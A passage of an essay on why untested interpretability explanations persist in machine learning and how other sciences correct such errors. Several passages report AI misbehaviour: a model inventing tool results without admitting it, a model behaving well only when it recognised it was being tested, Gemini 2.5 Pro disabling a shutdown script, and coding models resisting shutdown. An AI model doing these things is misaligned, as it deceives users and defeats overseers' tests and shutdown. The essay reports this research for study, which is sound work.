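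Bazzani and Mossing also gave Qwen clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of its activations at that point used phrases such as "mock license records". In transcripts where Qwen had invented nothing, only about 1% of descriptions suggested that it had. But results on this test varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use it to compare NLAs. On several of their other tests, scores stayed flat or fell with longer training, even while reconstruction kept improving.

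## Why untested explanations convince, get published and persist

Like the heatmaps and neuron labels that came before them, natural language autoencoders produce output that anyone can read at once but that takes real work to check. This does more harm because readers have trouble telling a sound explanation from a weak one. Psychologists have found that people overrate their understanding of everyday objects such as zippers, and later studies found similar overconfidence among data scientists using interpretability software. The ways researchers write, review and publish papers also contribute, but the evidence for these causes is more uneven.

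### Overrated understanding

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday things, before and after trying to explain them. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then used it to rate 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote an explanation of how the thing works, with each step causing the next, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

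They suspected that people mistake knowing what a device does for knowing how it works, and notice its visible parts but neglect the hidden ones. An attention heatmap is a visible part in much the same sense, but this is only an analogy, because the participants rated how well they understood zippers, not neural networks.

The effect has replicated, but the usual explanation for it is in doubt. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered experiments. In one, 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, explained one, and rated all six again. Ratings of the explained device fell, as in 2002. But in all three experiments people also reported knowing less about things they had not explained. After trying to explain how a zipper works, for example, they felt less sure of how snow forms. Two of the experiments included a control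 group that explained nothing, because people often give higher ratings the first time they answer such a question. So trying to explain something does lower people's confidence, but perhaps by making them feel less knowledgeable in general rather than by showing them the gaps in their knowledge of that thing.

Few readers of a paper write out its mechanism step by step. Redwood Research's team had to do something close to this for their own circuits to use causal scrubbing, and they found that their explanation of a small transformer was subtly wrong. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) adds that trust in authority may strengthen the illusion of understanding, since people can mistake a trusted source's shallow explanation for a deep one.

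### Neuroscience that adds nothing

In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested whether irrelevant science makes an explanation more satisfying. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes that study and repeats it in modified form. One of the 18 items in the 2008 study concerned the "curse of knowledge", the finding that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching their point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one, that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, only restated the finding. Some versions added that brain scans pointed to circuitry in the frontal lobe, a detail that explained nothing more.

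Weisberg's participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations. The irrelevant neuroscience sentence raised the ratings of bad explanations among novices and students but not among experts, who found good explanations less satisfying with it. People also find longer explanations more satisfying, so the sentence's length alone might have raised the ratings. *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) separated the two effects in a study of 322 people and found that length and neuroscience each raised satisfaction.

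Many people took the finding to be about brain pictures, a version that would neatly explain the success of saliency maps but that spread despite poor evidence. That evidence came mainly from a 2008 study by McCabe and Castel. Michael and colleagues (2013) combined its data with ten new experiments using the same materials and concluded that a brain image has little or no influence on whether people agree with an article. In *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, Farah and Hook point out that people also cited Weisberg's study as evidence about brain images, although it had not included any.

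Prior belief may do more than pictures to make an explanation convincing. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, gave people a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. Readers judged the study sound when its result agreed with what they already believed, and rated an otherwise identical study lower when it did not. A heatmap that highlights the dog in a photograph of a dog has the same advantage, because it matches where the viewer would have looked.

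Evidence still supports an effect of irrelevant text, though a modest one. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect among laypeople. The effect was stronger when people rated their own satisfaction than when they gave a jury verdict or judged how convincing something was, and stronger for text than for brain images.

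In their own online study, Väth and colleagues collected ratings from 430 people, ranging from some without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. The irrelevant sentence again raised ratings mostly among less expert people. The researchers were more struck by how little the quality of the explanation mattered. On a scale from −3 to +3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and restatements 0.20, and experts' ratings did not separate the two significantly better than other people's. Some people who had worked in the field for years gave a restatement 2 or 3 points.

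The results also depended heavily on the item. Väth and colleagues had used the curse-of-knowledge item in a lecture course since 2008, with a total of 887 students. On a scale from −2 to +2, the students rated the good explanation 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, the reverse of the famous effect. Anyone who had tested only that item would have concluded that irrelevant neuroscience makes explanations less appealing.

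### Data scientists and their tools

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that used 1994 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six used a generalized additive model, or GAM, which adds up one curve per input, so its charts show the calculation itself. The other five used SHAP, the method based on sharing out gains, to explain a more complex model. The researchers had altered the data to include problems that practitioners meet in their work, and asked questions that should have exposed these problems.

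| Problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| The model learned from 1994 data and may not suit today's | 10 of 11 |
| A few misclassified cases are a poor basis for improving the model | 8 of 11 |
| Missing ages had been filled in with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Education appeared twice under different names | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours had been split into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| The same employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |

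Participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. The missing ages produced a conspicuous spike at 38, because the researchers had put that age only into records of people with high incomes. One participant saw the spike and admitted not knowing the reason, but decided that it "makes sense" because the explanation clearly showed it. Others trusted the software because of its reputation, and one reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

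A survey of 197 data scientists then tested whether the content of the charts mattered. About half of them saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared as the most important. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable, so they took in some of the content. But they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, no more likely to mention a suspicion, and no less willing to deploy the model. Across all the groups, about two thirds gave the model a favourable rating for deployment. Fewer than 6% could say accurately what the scores on the charts' axes meant, and around half did not understand them at all.

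Participants read the GAM charts more accurately than the SHAP charts, but they over-trusted both. A GAM's charts show its actual calculation, so users can misread even a faithful explanation. Experience helped somewhat, as participants who had used machine learning for longer gave lower deployment ratings.

Everyone in the 2020 study used a tool, so it could not show whether the tools made people's judgments worse. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, added that comparison in a preregistered experiment with 119 practitioners. Those who had charts from a GAM or SHAP spent a fifth as much time on the task as those without, and their answers about the data and model were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools, which the researchers expected to make people think harder, did not solve the problem.

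The 2024 paper attributes this to satisficing, a term from economics and psychology for settling on an answer that seems good enough. In one of its examples, a practitioner wants to know which change would flip a model's prediction for a 37-year-old Titanic passenger from "survived" to "died". Raising the age to 70 would not flip it, because the passenger travelled first class, which outweighs age. But someone with a chart of the effect of age can still choose this change, because older passengers were less likely to survive, and not check it by running the model on the changed data.

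### A wrong reason for a method that works

Researchers can also settle for a plausible answer, as they did with batch normalization, or BatchNorm. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced this technique in 2015 to speed up training. A network trains on small batches of examples. For each activation x, BatchNorm subtracts the batch average μ, divides by the standard deviation σ (a measure of spread), and then applies two learned numbers, γ and β:

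y = γ (x − μ)/σ + β

Suppose an activation is 3 for one example and 7 for another. Then μ is 5 and σ is 2, so the normalized values are −1 and 1. If a training step changes the earlier layers so that the same two examples give 13 and 17, the normalized values are still −1 and 1, and the next layer receives the same input.

During training, the inputs to each layer keep changing because the layers before it are also learning. Ioffe and Szegedy called this change "internal covariate shift" and thought BatchNorm worked by reducing it. The technique was very successful, and by 2018 their paper had more than 6,000 citations.

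The internal covariate shift explanation spread along with batch normalization. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) quotes a later paper that calls it "well-known" that internal covariate shift makes deep networks very hard to optimize. Yet the 2015 BatchNorm paper never specified how to measure the change in the activations, so the claim was too vague to be true or false. The name was also misleading. In statistics, "covariate shift" means that the inputs change while the correct answer for each input stays the same. By 2018, a Google Scholar search for "covariate shift" returned the BatchNorm paper first.

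Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the explanation by reintroducing the shift. They trained an image network with BatchNorm and, after each normalization, added random noise whose average and spread changed at every training step. This made each layer's inputs less stable than in a network without BatchNorm. The noisy network still trained almost as fast as the one with ordinary BatchNorm, and much faster than the one without. The same noise stopped the network without BatchNorm from training at all.

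Santurkar and colleagues also tried a measure closer to the original worry, since a defender could object that the average and spread were the wrong measure. Training updates all layers at once, using gradients computed before any of them has changed. For each layer, they compared its gradient G with the gradient G′ it would have had after the earlier layers were updated, and defined the shift as ‖G − G′‖.

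For example, a tiny network multiplies the input 1 by w₁ = 2 and then by w₂ = 1, and the correct output is 1. With the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the gradient for w₂ is (w₁w₂ − 1)w₁ = 2. If the first layer takes a step that lowers w₁ to 1.5, the gradient for w₂ becomes 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. The second layer's step is still based on the old gradient of 2, so the shift is 2 − 0.75 = 1.25.

By this measure, networks with BatchNorm had at least as much shift as those without it. The difference was largest in a 25-layer network with no max(0, …) units. It had almost no shift without BatchNorm, but adding BatchNorm made the two gradients almost unrelated, even though it greatly improved training.

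Santurkar and colleagues proposed that BatchNorm instead makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights change. The gradient then stays reliable over a longer distance, so training can take larger steps. They measured this smoothness directly and proved that BatchNorm increases it under certain conditions. Other ways of normalizing the activations also gave smoother losses and fast training, even though the distributions shifted more than they did without normalization. The evidence against the old explanation is stronger than the evidence for the new one. When noise brought back the shift that BatchNorm was supposed to remove, BatchNorm still helped training, whereas the evidence for smoothness is mainly that it appears together with fast training.

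### Guesses written as facts

Lipton and Steinhardt used BatchNorm to illustrate a general habit of presenting speculation as explanation. Readers accept the speculation because it appears in a scientific paper by presumed experts. They included examples from their own work. Steinhardt had written that data with many irrelevant features gives an attacker more room to attack, but had not run an experiment on the number of features. They later said they had wanted to share half-formed intuitions and had been reluctant to label a core part of an argument as speculative.

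Lipton also recalled that, early in his doctorate, an experienced colleague advised him to put more equations in a paper. The colleague was describing what convinces reviewers, not recommending it as good science. The advice has some experimental support. Michael and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Eriksson in which meaningless mathematics improved people's ratings of abstracts.

Names can also make an untested explanation convincing. Lipton and Steinhardt criticized technical terms whose everyday meaning implies a claim that nobody has argued for, such as "reading comprehension" for a score on a particular dataset. "Attention" may be another example. Someone told that a network "attends" to a word may assume, before seeing any evidence, that the word mattered. We can only guess how much the name contributed to the popularity of attention heatmaps.

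Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos brought this criticism to interpretability in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), using saliency maps and single neurons as case studies. They argued that researchers relied too much on intuition from individual examples, and that this had sometimes produced only the appearance of progress. Their criticism fits the early saliency papers, several of which judged maps by eye, better than it fits the attention dispute, in which researchers did test attention weights and disagreed largely about what counts as an explanation.

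### What authors leave out

Authors have reasons not to publish their doubts about a method. Ryan Lowe described his own case in The Gradient's *Introducing Retrospectives* (2019). In 2017 he had co-authored a paper on ADEM, a network that scores the replies of dialogue systems, which won an award at a leading conference. The paper reported that ADEM tended to favour short replies, but not that it had performed poorly when Lowe tried it on data from another project. He had attributed the poor performance to how the data were collected.

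Other researchers later told Lowe that ADEM did not work well for them, and a student found that it scored short replies higher even when they made no sense. Lowe began telling people in conversation that he would not use it yet, but he did not update the paper because that would have required rigorous new tests and he saw little reward for the effort. He called the gap between what authors know and what they print "paper debt". His admission covers only one case, so it does not show how common such omissions are.

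Selecting examples has a similar effect, even when no experiment is concealed. If a worthless method produces a sensible-looking heatmap for one image in ten, an author with 40 images will have about four convincing heatmaps, enough to fill a figure. Choosing examples at random, as Bahdanau and colleagues mostly did, guards against this, as does reporting a score over all the examples. Without either, readers cannot tell whether the examples they see are typical.

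*Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter et al., 2024) argues that machine learning reviewers rely too much on accuracy scores because these are easier to judge than a paper's worth. Interpretability methods usually have no such score, so a convincing picture or label can take its place.

### What reviewers ask for

Lipton and Steinhardt, like Karl and colleagues, say that reviewers favour new methods. The large share of new methods in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues is consistent with this, but it could also arise because researchers prefer inventing methods to testing them. Karl and colleagues add that re-implementing and comparing existing methods would be valuable, but that researchers seldom do it because a new method is much more likely to be published.

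The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, whose group studies how neural networks fail as models of the mind, has published some of the reviews his group's papers received. He reports that editors and reviewers seldom disputed the findings but complained that the papers offered no remedy. One reviewer at a machine learning conference kept a negative recommendation because the paper did not suggest a way to overcome the problem it described. Another thought a paper would have been stronger if it had proposed a way to fix the networks. Bowers thinks such complaints misunderstand science, because refuting a published conclusion is a contribution even if no one has a better one.

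These are the experiences of one group with rejected papers to defend, and Karl and colleagues also acknowledge having had papers rejected. They soften the complaint by arguing that papers exposing weaknesses in an established method are better regarded, and appear more often, than papers about a new method that failed. The history of interpretability partly supports this. NIPS accepted the randomization test for saliency maps in 2018, although the paper offered no replacement for the maps that failed. So refutations of well-known claims can get published, but if an author quietly drops a method after it fails, there is no public record of the failure.

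### When most published tests agree

*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models how publication bias affects which claims become accepted as facts. In the model, researchers test one claim repeatedly, and any test may give the wrong result. Journals publish negative results less often than positive ones. Readers revise their belief in the claim after each published result, without allowing for the results they never see. The community accepts the claim as a fact once belief passes a high threshold and rejects it once belief falls below a low one. In this model, false claims are often accepted as facts unless journals publish enough negative results.

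Suppose that a claim is false, that 20% of tests nevertheless come out positive, and that journals publish all the positive results and 10% of the negative ones. Out of 25 tests, 5 are positive and 20 are negative, and 2 of the negative ones appear in print. Readers see seven results, and five of them support the claim:

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.71

Now suppose that 80% of tests of a true claim come out positive. Each positive result is then four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so it multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4, and each negative result divides them by 4. The table shows what three readers conclude if they start at even odds.

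| Reader | Odds after reading |
|---|---|
| Sees the 7 published results and takes them at face value | 64 to 1 in favour |
| Sees the same 7 results and knows the publication rates | 29 to 1 against |
| Sees all 25 results | about a billion to 1 against |

The well-informed reader draws the right conclusion from the same seven papers, because two published negative results are strong evidence against the claim when most negative results go unpublished. With these error rates, naive readers tend to come to believe the false claim whenever journals publish fewer than a quarter of the negative results.

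This can happen even if every published result is reported honestly. But the publication rates here are invented, and the model assumes that people keep testing the claim. Many interpretability claims were not tested repeatedly. Internal covariate shift, for example, spread for about three years through citation rather than a series of favourable tests. The model better fits questions such as whether sparse autoencoders help with practical tasks. Many groups have tried to answer that question, and some will have dropped a disappointing attempt without writing it up.

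### Use after refutation

Some explanations persist after a good test has produced evidence against them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Shift and Scale Parameters in BatchNorm* (2023) still calls internal covariate shift "a known issue for deep neural nets", five years after the noise experiment. It is more careful about BatchNorm itself, attributing the idea that BatchNorm works by reducing this shift to the method's creators. Guided Backpropagation and the use of causal tracing to choose which layers to edit also persisted after tests produced evidence against them.

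There are also signs of correction in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), which says that reducing internal covariate shift "seems not to be a valid explanation". It describes BatchNorm as making the loss smoother and mentions that other researchers have proposed alternatives.

These individual cases do not show whether refuted explanations became less common overall. Citation counts would not show this either. People cite the BatchNorm paper mainly because they use BatchNorm, which works, and critics of a saliency method also cite the paper that introduced it. Measuring the change would require sorting citations by what each author claims and comparing the years before and after the refutation.

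The persistence of untested explanations is easier to document than the reasons for it. Convenient software is the best-supported reason. Some of Kaur's participants said they trusted a tool because it was public and popular, so a method that many people can run in a line or two of code may gain credibility as it spreads. But the reasons people give in an interview for trusting a tool may differ from what determines which method they use at work.

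Outside demand may also be a cause, though there is less evidence for it. Regulators, customers and funders want explanations, and a plausible one is easier to produce than a faithful one. There is a hint of how this might work in Kaur's survey, where some data scientists, asked how they would persuade a customer to accept the model, relied on the charts and on stories they had built around them. But the customer was hypothetical, and the survey did not cover regulation or funding.

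The idea that sunk investment helps untested explanations persist is also mostly conjecture. A group that has spent years on a method has reasons to keep going. But Smith and colleagues suspected that their field had over-invested in sparse autoencoders, and they cut back their own work on them.

### The case for loose ideas

Requiring researchers to test every explanation before publishing it would also have drawbacks. Researchers entering a new area have to start from intuitions they cannot yet state precisely, and Lipton and Steinhardt accept speculation as a legitimate way to share them. Leavitt and Morcos also want researchers to start from intuition, provided they turn it into a falsifiable hypothesis. Karl and colleagues worry that reviewers already discourage speculative ideas by rewarding only those that improve a score.

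BatchNorm is a good argument for this view. A vague and probably wrong idea about shifting layer inputs led Ioffe and Szegedy to a technique that almost everyone adopted. If reviewers had insisted on proof of the mechanism, the technique might have arrived later, and Santurkar and colleagues would have had nothing to investigate. Interpretability has similar examples on a smaller scale. Grad-CAM maps pointed to gender bias in a network trained to distinguish doctors from nurses, and sparse autoencoder latents led researchers to flaws in their data.

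In each of these cases, people could check the useful result without relying on the explanation. BatchNorm speeds up training whatever the reason, and anyone can count the nurses in a set of photographs. But when no such check is available, an explanation of why a network made a diagnosis is useful to a doctor only if it is right.

Authors can publish a speculation without presenting it as a finding. Lipton and Steinhardt praise the paper that introduced dropout for keeping its long comparison of the technique to sexual reproduction in a section headed "Motivation". They also praise a guide to training neural networks that told readers to challenge its recommendations, because many had never been formally validated.

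## How neuroscience, psychology and machine learning correct such errors

An explanation labelled as a guess still needs to be tested, and other sciences have learned how easily a bad test can support a false claim. From about 2009, researchers in brain imaging and psychology showed that some of their standard procedures could turn noise into publishable findings, and both fields changed how they analyse and publish data. Interpretability researchers have started to adopt these reforms. Unlike neuroscientists, they can also test their methods on as many untrained copies of a network as they like.

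### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

Functional MRI divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and measures a signal in each one that depends on blood oxygen. Researchers then test whether each voxel's signal changes with what the person is seeing or doing. In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues scanned a dead Atlantic salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it to judge their emotions. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts, a type of analysis common at the time found voxels in the fish that seemed to respond to the photographs.

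The mistake was to judge each of thousands of tests as if it were the only one. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed a threshold that noise should pass one time in a thousand, so about eight would be expected to pass from noise alone. Neighbouring voxels share noise, so a small cluster can easily appear by chance. When Bennett's team corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained.

Most laboratories already made this correction, but Bennett's group found that between a quarter and two fifths of the imaging papers in several leading journals omitted it. By 2012 the share had reportedly fallen to about a tenth, although the salmon study was not the only source of pressure on researchers to correct their results.

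A statistical correction can also fail if it rests on a wrong assumption about the noise. In 2016, Anders Eklund and colleagues took scans of 499 healthy people at rest, split them into random groups and tested for differences between the groups, where there should be none. A sound method should find a difference in 5% of comparisons, but the main software packages, with some common settings, found one in up to 70%. The packages relied on wrong assumptions about how noise spreads between neighbouring voxels, which matters when researchers test whole clusters. Eklund and colleagues first wrote that this called some 40,000 studies into question. They later withdrew that number in a published correction, and one of them put the number of affected studies in the thousands. Refutations of saliency maps and sparse autoencoders were also narrowed in this way.

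Other critics found problems that also arise in interpreting neural networks. Edward Vul and colleagues showed that some studies had picked out voxels because they correlated with a personality score, then reported the strength of the correlation in those same voxels. This inflates the correlation, much as a neuron's label looks better when tested on the ten sentences used to choose it. Russell Poldrack warned against inferring a mental process from an active brain region when that region takes part in many processes. In 2020, a group led by Rotem Botvinik-Nezer gave 70 teams the same scans and nine hypotheses to test. No two teams analysed the data the same way, and they disagreed considerably about several hypotheses.

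### Psychology repeats its experiments

Psychologists tested their literature by repeating published experiments. The largest early effort, by the Open Science Collaboration in 2015, covered 100 studies. Although 97% of the original studies had reported a statistically significant effect, only 36% of the replications found one, and the average effect was about half as large.

A failed replication does not prove the original finding wrong, since the second experiment may have missed a real effect by chance or differed from the first in some way that mattered. In 2018, a project called Many Labs 2 repeated 28 findings on 125 groups of people around the world, and about half the findings replicated. Results for a given finding varied fairly little between groups, so differences between places and people probably explain few of the failures.

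The reforms that followed included larger samples, preregistration (publishing the analysis plan before seeing the data) and registered reports. For a registered report, a journal reviews the question and method before the researchers collect data, and promises to publish whatever the result. In terms of Nissen and colleagues' model of publication bias, registered reports raise the share of negative results that are published from a small fraction to nearly all.

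Registered reports seem to change what gets published. Anne Scheel and colleagues compared 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 registered reports and found that 96% of the ordinary papers confirmed their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the registered reports. Some of the gap may come from the choice of topics, because researchers tend to use the format for claims they doubt, and many registered reports are replications. But a success rate of 96% is hard to reach honestly unless researchers test only what they already know.

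It is harder to show whether the reforms make findings more reliable. A much-publicized 2023 paper reported that new findings from four laboratories replicated very well when the laboratories used preregistration and large samples. The journal retracted it in 2024, partly because the authors had wrongly said that they preregistered their central analysis.

### Sentiment in a network that has learned nothing

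*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which appeared in December 2025 and has since been revised, applies these lessons to neural networks. The researchers first created an equivalent of the dead salmon by giving BERT completely random weights. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over the words. They then split each layer's activations into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and tested each component for a correlation with the sentiment of the review. Some components in the random network passed the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

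Simple arithmetic explains why. Suppose a researcher tests ten components in each of 12 layers, which makes 120 tests. If nothing is there, the expected number of false findings is

120 × 0.05 = 6

and, if the tests are independent, the chance of finding nothing at all is 0.95¹²⁰, or about 0.2%. The plainest remedy, called a Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. That lowers it to about 0.0004 here and would remove nearly all the false findings. The researchers left the correction out on purpose, to imitate the salmon study.

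A correction would not have helped with their second demonstration. A probe trained on the random network's activations also predicted sentiment better than guessing, and not by a fluke, since information about the words survives random layers. For cases like this the researchers propose comparing the trained network with many random ones:

p = (1 + number of random runs scoring at least as high) / (B + 1)

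B is the number of random networks, and the score can be any measure of how well an explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy. If training made no difference, the trained network would be one of B + 1 equivalent networks and would score highest with probability 1/(B + 1). With B = 20, a trained network that outscores every random one gets p = 1/21, or 0.048, just under the usual threshold. If one random network matches its score, p rises to 2/21, or 0.095.

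Twenty random networks are enough for one test at the 0.05 threshold. If the test is repeated at each of BERT's 12 layers, a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/12, or 1/240, and reaching it takes at least 239 random networks.

The film-sentiment probes on trained BERT, described earlier, failed this test. Probes for parts of speech beat guessing at every layer, but they beat the random networks only at the middle layers, and by a much smaller margin. The other layers contain information about parts of speech, but most of it comes from the numbers that represent each word.

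They also repeated an experiment by Gurnee and Tegmark, who had trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations and taken the results as evidence that the model represents space. In a small model, Pythia-160m, the numbers that represent the words in a place's name already accounted for about 45% of the variation in coordinates. Passing them through layers with random weights reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was far too large to be chance. This supports a weaker form of the claim, that the model's layers build up some information about location, but much of a probe's raw score comes from information that was already in the numbers representing the words.

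### Four ways for an explanation to fail

Comparison with a random network is an easy test to pass, as the researchers acknowledge. They sort the failures of interpretability methods into four kinds, which need different remedies.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result comes from chance, or changes with the random seed, data or settings | Active voxels in a dead fish | Repeat runs and correct for the number of tests |
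| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | Separate scores for "not" and "good", which matter only together | Allow other kinds of explanation |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two ways of computing XOR | Use more varied interventions, or restrict the explanations allowed |
| Mismatch | Researchers measure one thing and claim another | Citing a probe's accuracy as proof that a network uses a property | Measure what the claim is about |

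The paper regards non-identifiability as the deepest of these problems, because more data does not solve it. To define it, the researchers describe an explanation as a simpler model that has to answer questions about the network. Some of the questions concern its ordinary behaviour, and others concern what it would do if someone changed an activation. Three choices then define the task: which questions count, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure a wrong answer. An explanation e gets the score

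L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures the error. The task is identifiable if exactly one of the allowed explanations has the lowest score.

A small example shows how the choice of questions matters. An input X is 0 or 1. Units A and B both copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Each explanation in the table includes only the units it lists, with the others fixed at zero.

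| Question | Network | Only A | Only B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output when X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output when X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output when X = 0 and someone sets A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Output when X = 0 and someone sets B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Testing only ordinary inputs cannot distinguish the three explanations. Preferring simpler explanations does not help either, since "only A" and "only B" are symmetric and therefore equally simple. Only "both" predicts the results of the interventions in the last two rows without error. Those interventions are easy to choose here because everything about the network is known. In a large network, a backup pathway may switch on only in certain contexts, and nobody has a general way to find the interventions that would reveal it.

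### What to report

The paper therefore advises authors to say which behaviour they are explaining, on which inputs, and how badly their best explanation still fits. They should check whether other explanations fit as well and report all that do. They should show how much the result varies with seeds, data and analysis choices, and compare it with a randomized baseline suited to the claim. They should also state whether the claim is about what can be read from the network, what changes its output or how it works. Authors need not use the notation, as long as they could state their three choices if asked.

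Most of these checks take little work. Researchers can rotate a layer's activations at random or shuffle the labels without retraining the network, and they can reuse saved activations to estimate how much a result varies. Repeating a study on other models takes more work, and few people do it. Biderman and colleagues note that most studies of circuits look at a single model, and often at a single saved copy of it. Someone who finds a circuit in GPT-2 Small typically does not know whether it also exists in GPT-2 Medium, or in a GPT-2 Small trained from a different random start.

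*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* responds to critics who want better methods rather than more statistics by arguing that many of the better methods were statistical remedies under other names. Control tasks for probes are an example. Other critics are realists, who believe that a network runs one particular algorithm and that researchers should find it. The paper argues that they need identifiability more than anyone, because evidence that fits several algorithms cannot show which one is real. It also warns engineers who would judge an explanation only by its usefulness that a benchmark of usefulness can produce spurious results too if nobody runs a baseline.

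These are good replies, but, as the paper admits, authors can still choose the questions and the list of allowed explanations so that their favourite wins, as long as they say so. The framework is also not meant for exploratory work, which generates hypotheses and is where sparse autoencoders have done best. No one has yet done a comparison like Scheel's in interpretability to show whether papers that follow the advice reach different conclusions from papers that ignore it. The random-network test is most likely to spread, because it takes only a few lines of code and produces a single number.

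### Judging methods by a task

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team sided with the engineers in favor of testing methods on practical tasks. The team had spent much of 2024 comparing designs for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by how well they rebuilt activations with few active latents. The designs improved on this measure, but nobody could say what practical benefit the somewhat smaller error brought. The team learned more by testing SAEs on tasks such as detecting harmful requests, where ordinary probes performed better.

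The team therefore recommended that researchers choose a proxy task early. This is an objective task that they can attempt on today's models, and success at it should make them believe they are closer to their real goal. The task need not be practical, and testing a prediction counts if the prediction follows from an explanation and could turn out false. The team also advised trying the simplest method first and checking after about two weeks of open-ended exploration whether the work had led to anything testable.

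Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, apparently because it had become good at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, its rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. SAE latents did no better at this than a direction found by simpler means. The DeepMind team noted that the direction might also contain something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could cause the behaviour it seemed to uncover, but they did not think this had happened.

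In the other example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of problems. This looked like self-preservation, but the model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. The researchers could test this explanation without examining the network's internals. They changed the prompt to say that shutting down took priority, and the model then complied every time, as expected if confusion was the cause. However, another group found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt.

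One danger, which the DeepMind team acknowledged, is that people will optimize the proxy and lose sight of the goal. The team gave the example of a lie detector that looks for a model writing that it ought to lie. The detector would score perfectly on a test set full of such admissions but miss a model that lies without announcing it. Auditing games have a similar weakness. In an early one, the auditors could search a collection of training documents that included some obviously suspicious ones, so auditors with a good search tool could win without understanding much about the model. The DeepMind team recommended continuing to look for flaws in the proxy and replacing it once it stops tracking the goal. This is sensible, since reconstruction error also seemed a reasonable proxy when people adopted it, but it depends on researchers wanting to find fault with a test they are passing.

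Others objected that the approach gives up too much. The team had once aimed to reverse-engineer networks almost completely and now thought this was out of reach. One critic argued that the most important discoveries come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The team agreed that some researchers should continue with ambitious reverse-engineering, and its members disagreed about how many. But it thought curiosity-driven research already attracts more people than its results justify, because researchers enjoy it.

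Biderman and colleagues make a stronger case for ambition than the appeal to great names. They argue that a recipe can produce a desired property in a model without anyone knowing why it works, so it may be useful without being an explanation. BatchNorm sped up training whether or not it reduced internal covariate shift, so good results on a task would not have exposed that explanation as wrong. Biderman and colleagues also want more demanding tests of the theory, such as predicting before training which behaviours a model will develop. This is still a task with a right answer, so the two camps are closer than they seem. They differ mainly over whether a correct prediction is the goal or a sign of progress towards a theory.

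### A track for refutations

A better test does little good if its result appears only in a blog post. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that the large conferences have no procedure for correcting the papers they publish. Journals can attach a correction or force a retraction, but conferences have no permanent editors to do this and leave it to the authors. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that better reviewing is unlikely to solve the problem, because reviewers are unpaid and have a few weeks to judge a paper, while finding a deep flaw often takes longer. NeurIPS alone received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025.

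Some corrections in machine learning are never formally published, and others get little attention. One person found that a new training method had beaten only a badly tuned rival, but posted this on Twitter and never wrote it up, believing that the field would not value such a paper. A critique of a famous paper on misleading images, published in the journal Distill, has 2% as many citations as the paper itself. The method Doc2Vec has been cited almost 14,000 times, although one of its two inventors has said publicly that the other's results could not be reproduced. Readers can learn this only by piecing together comments online.

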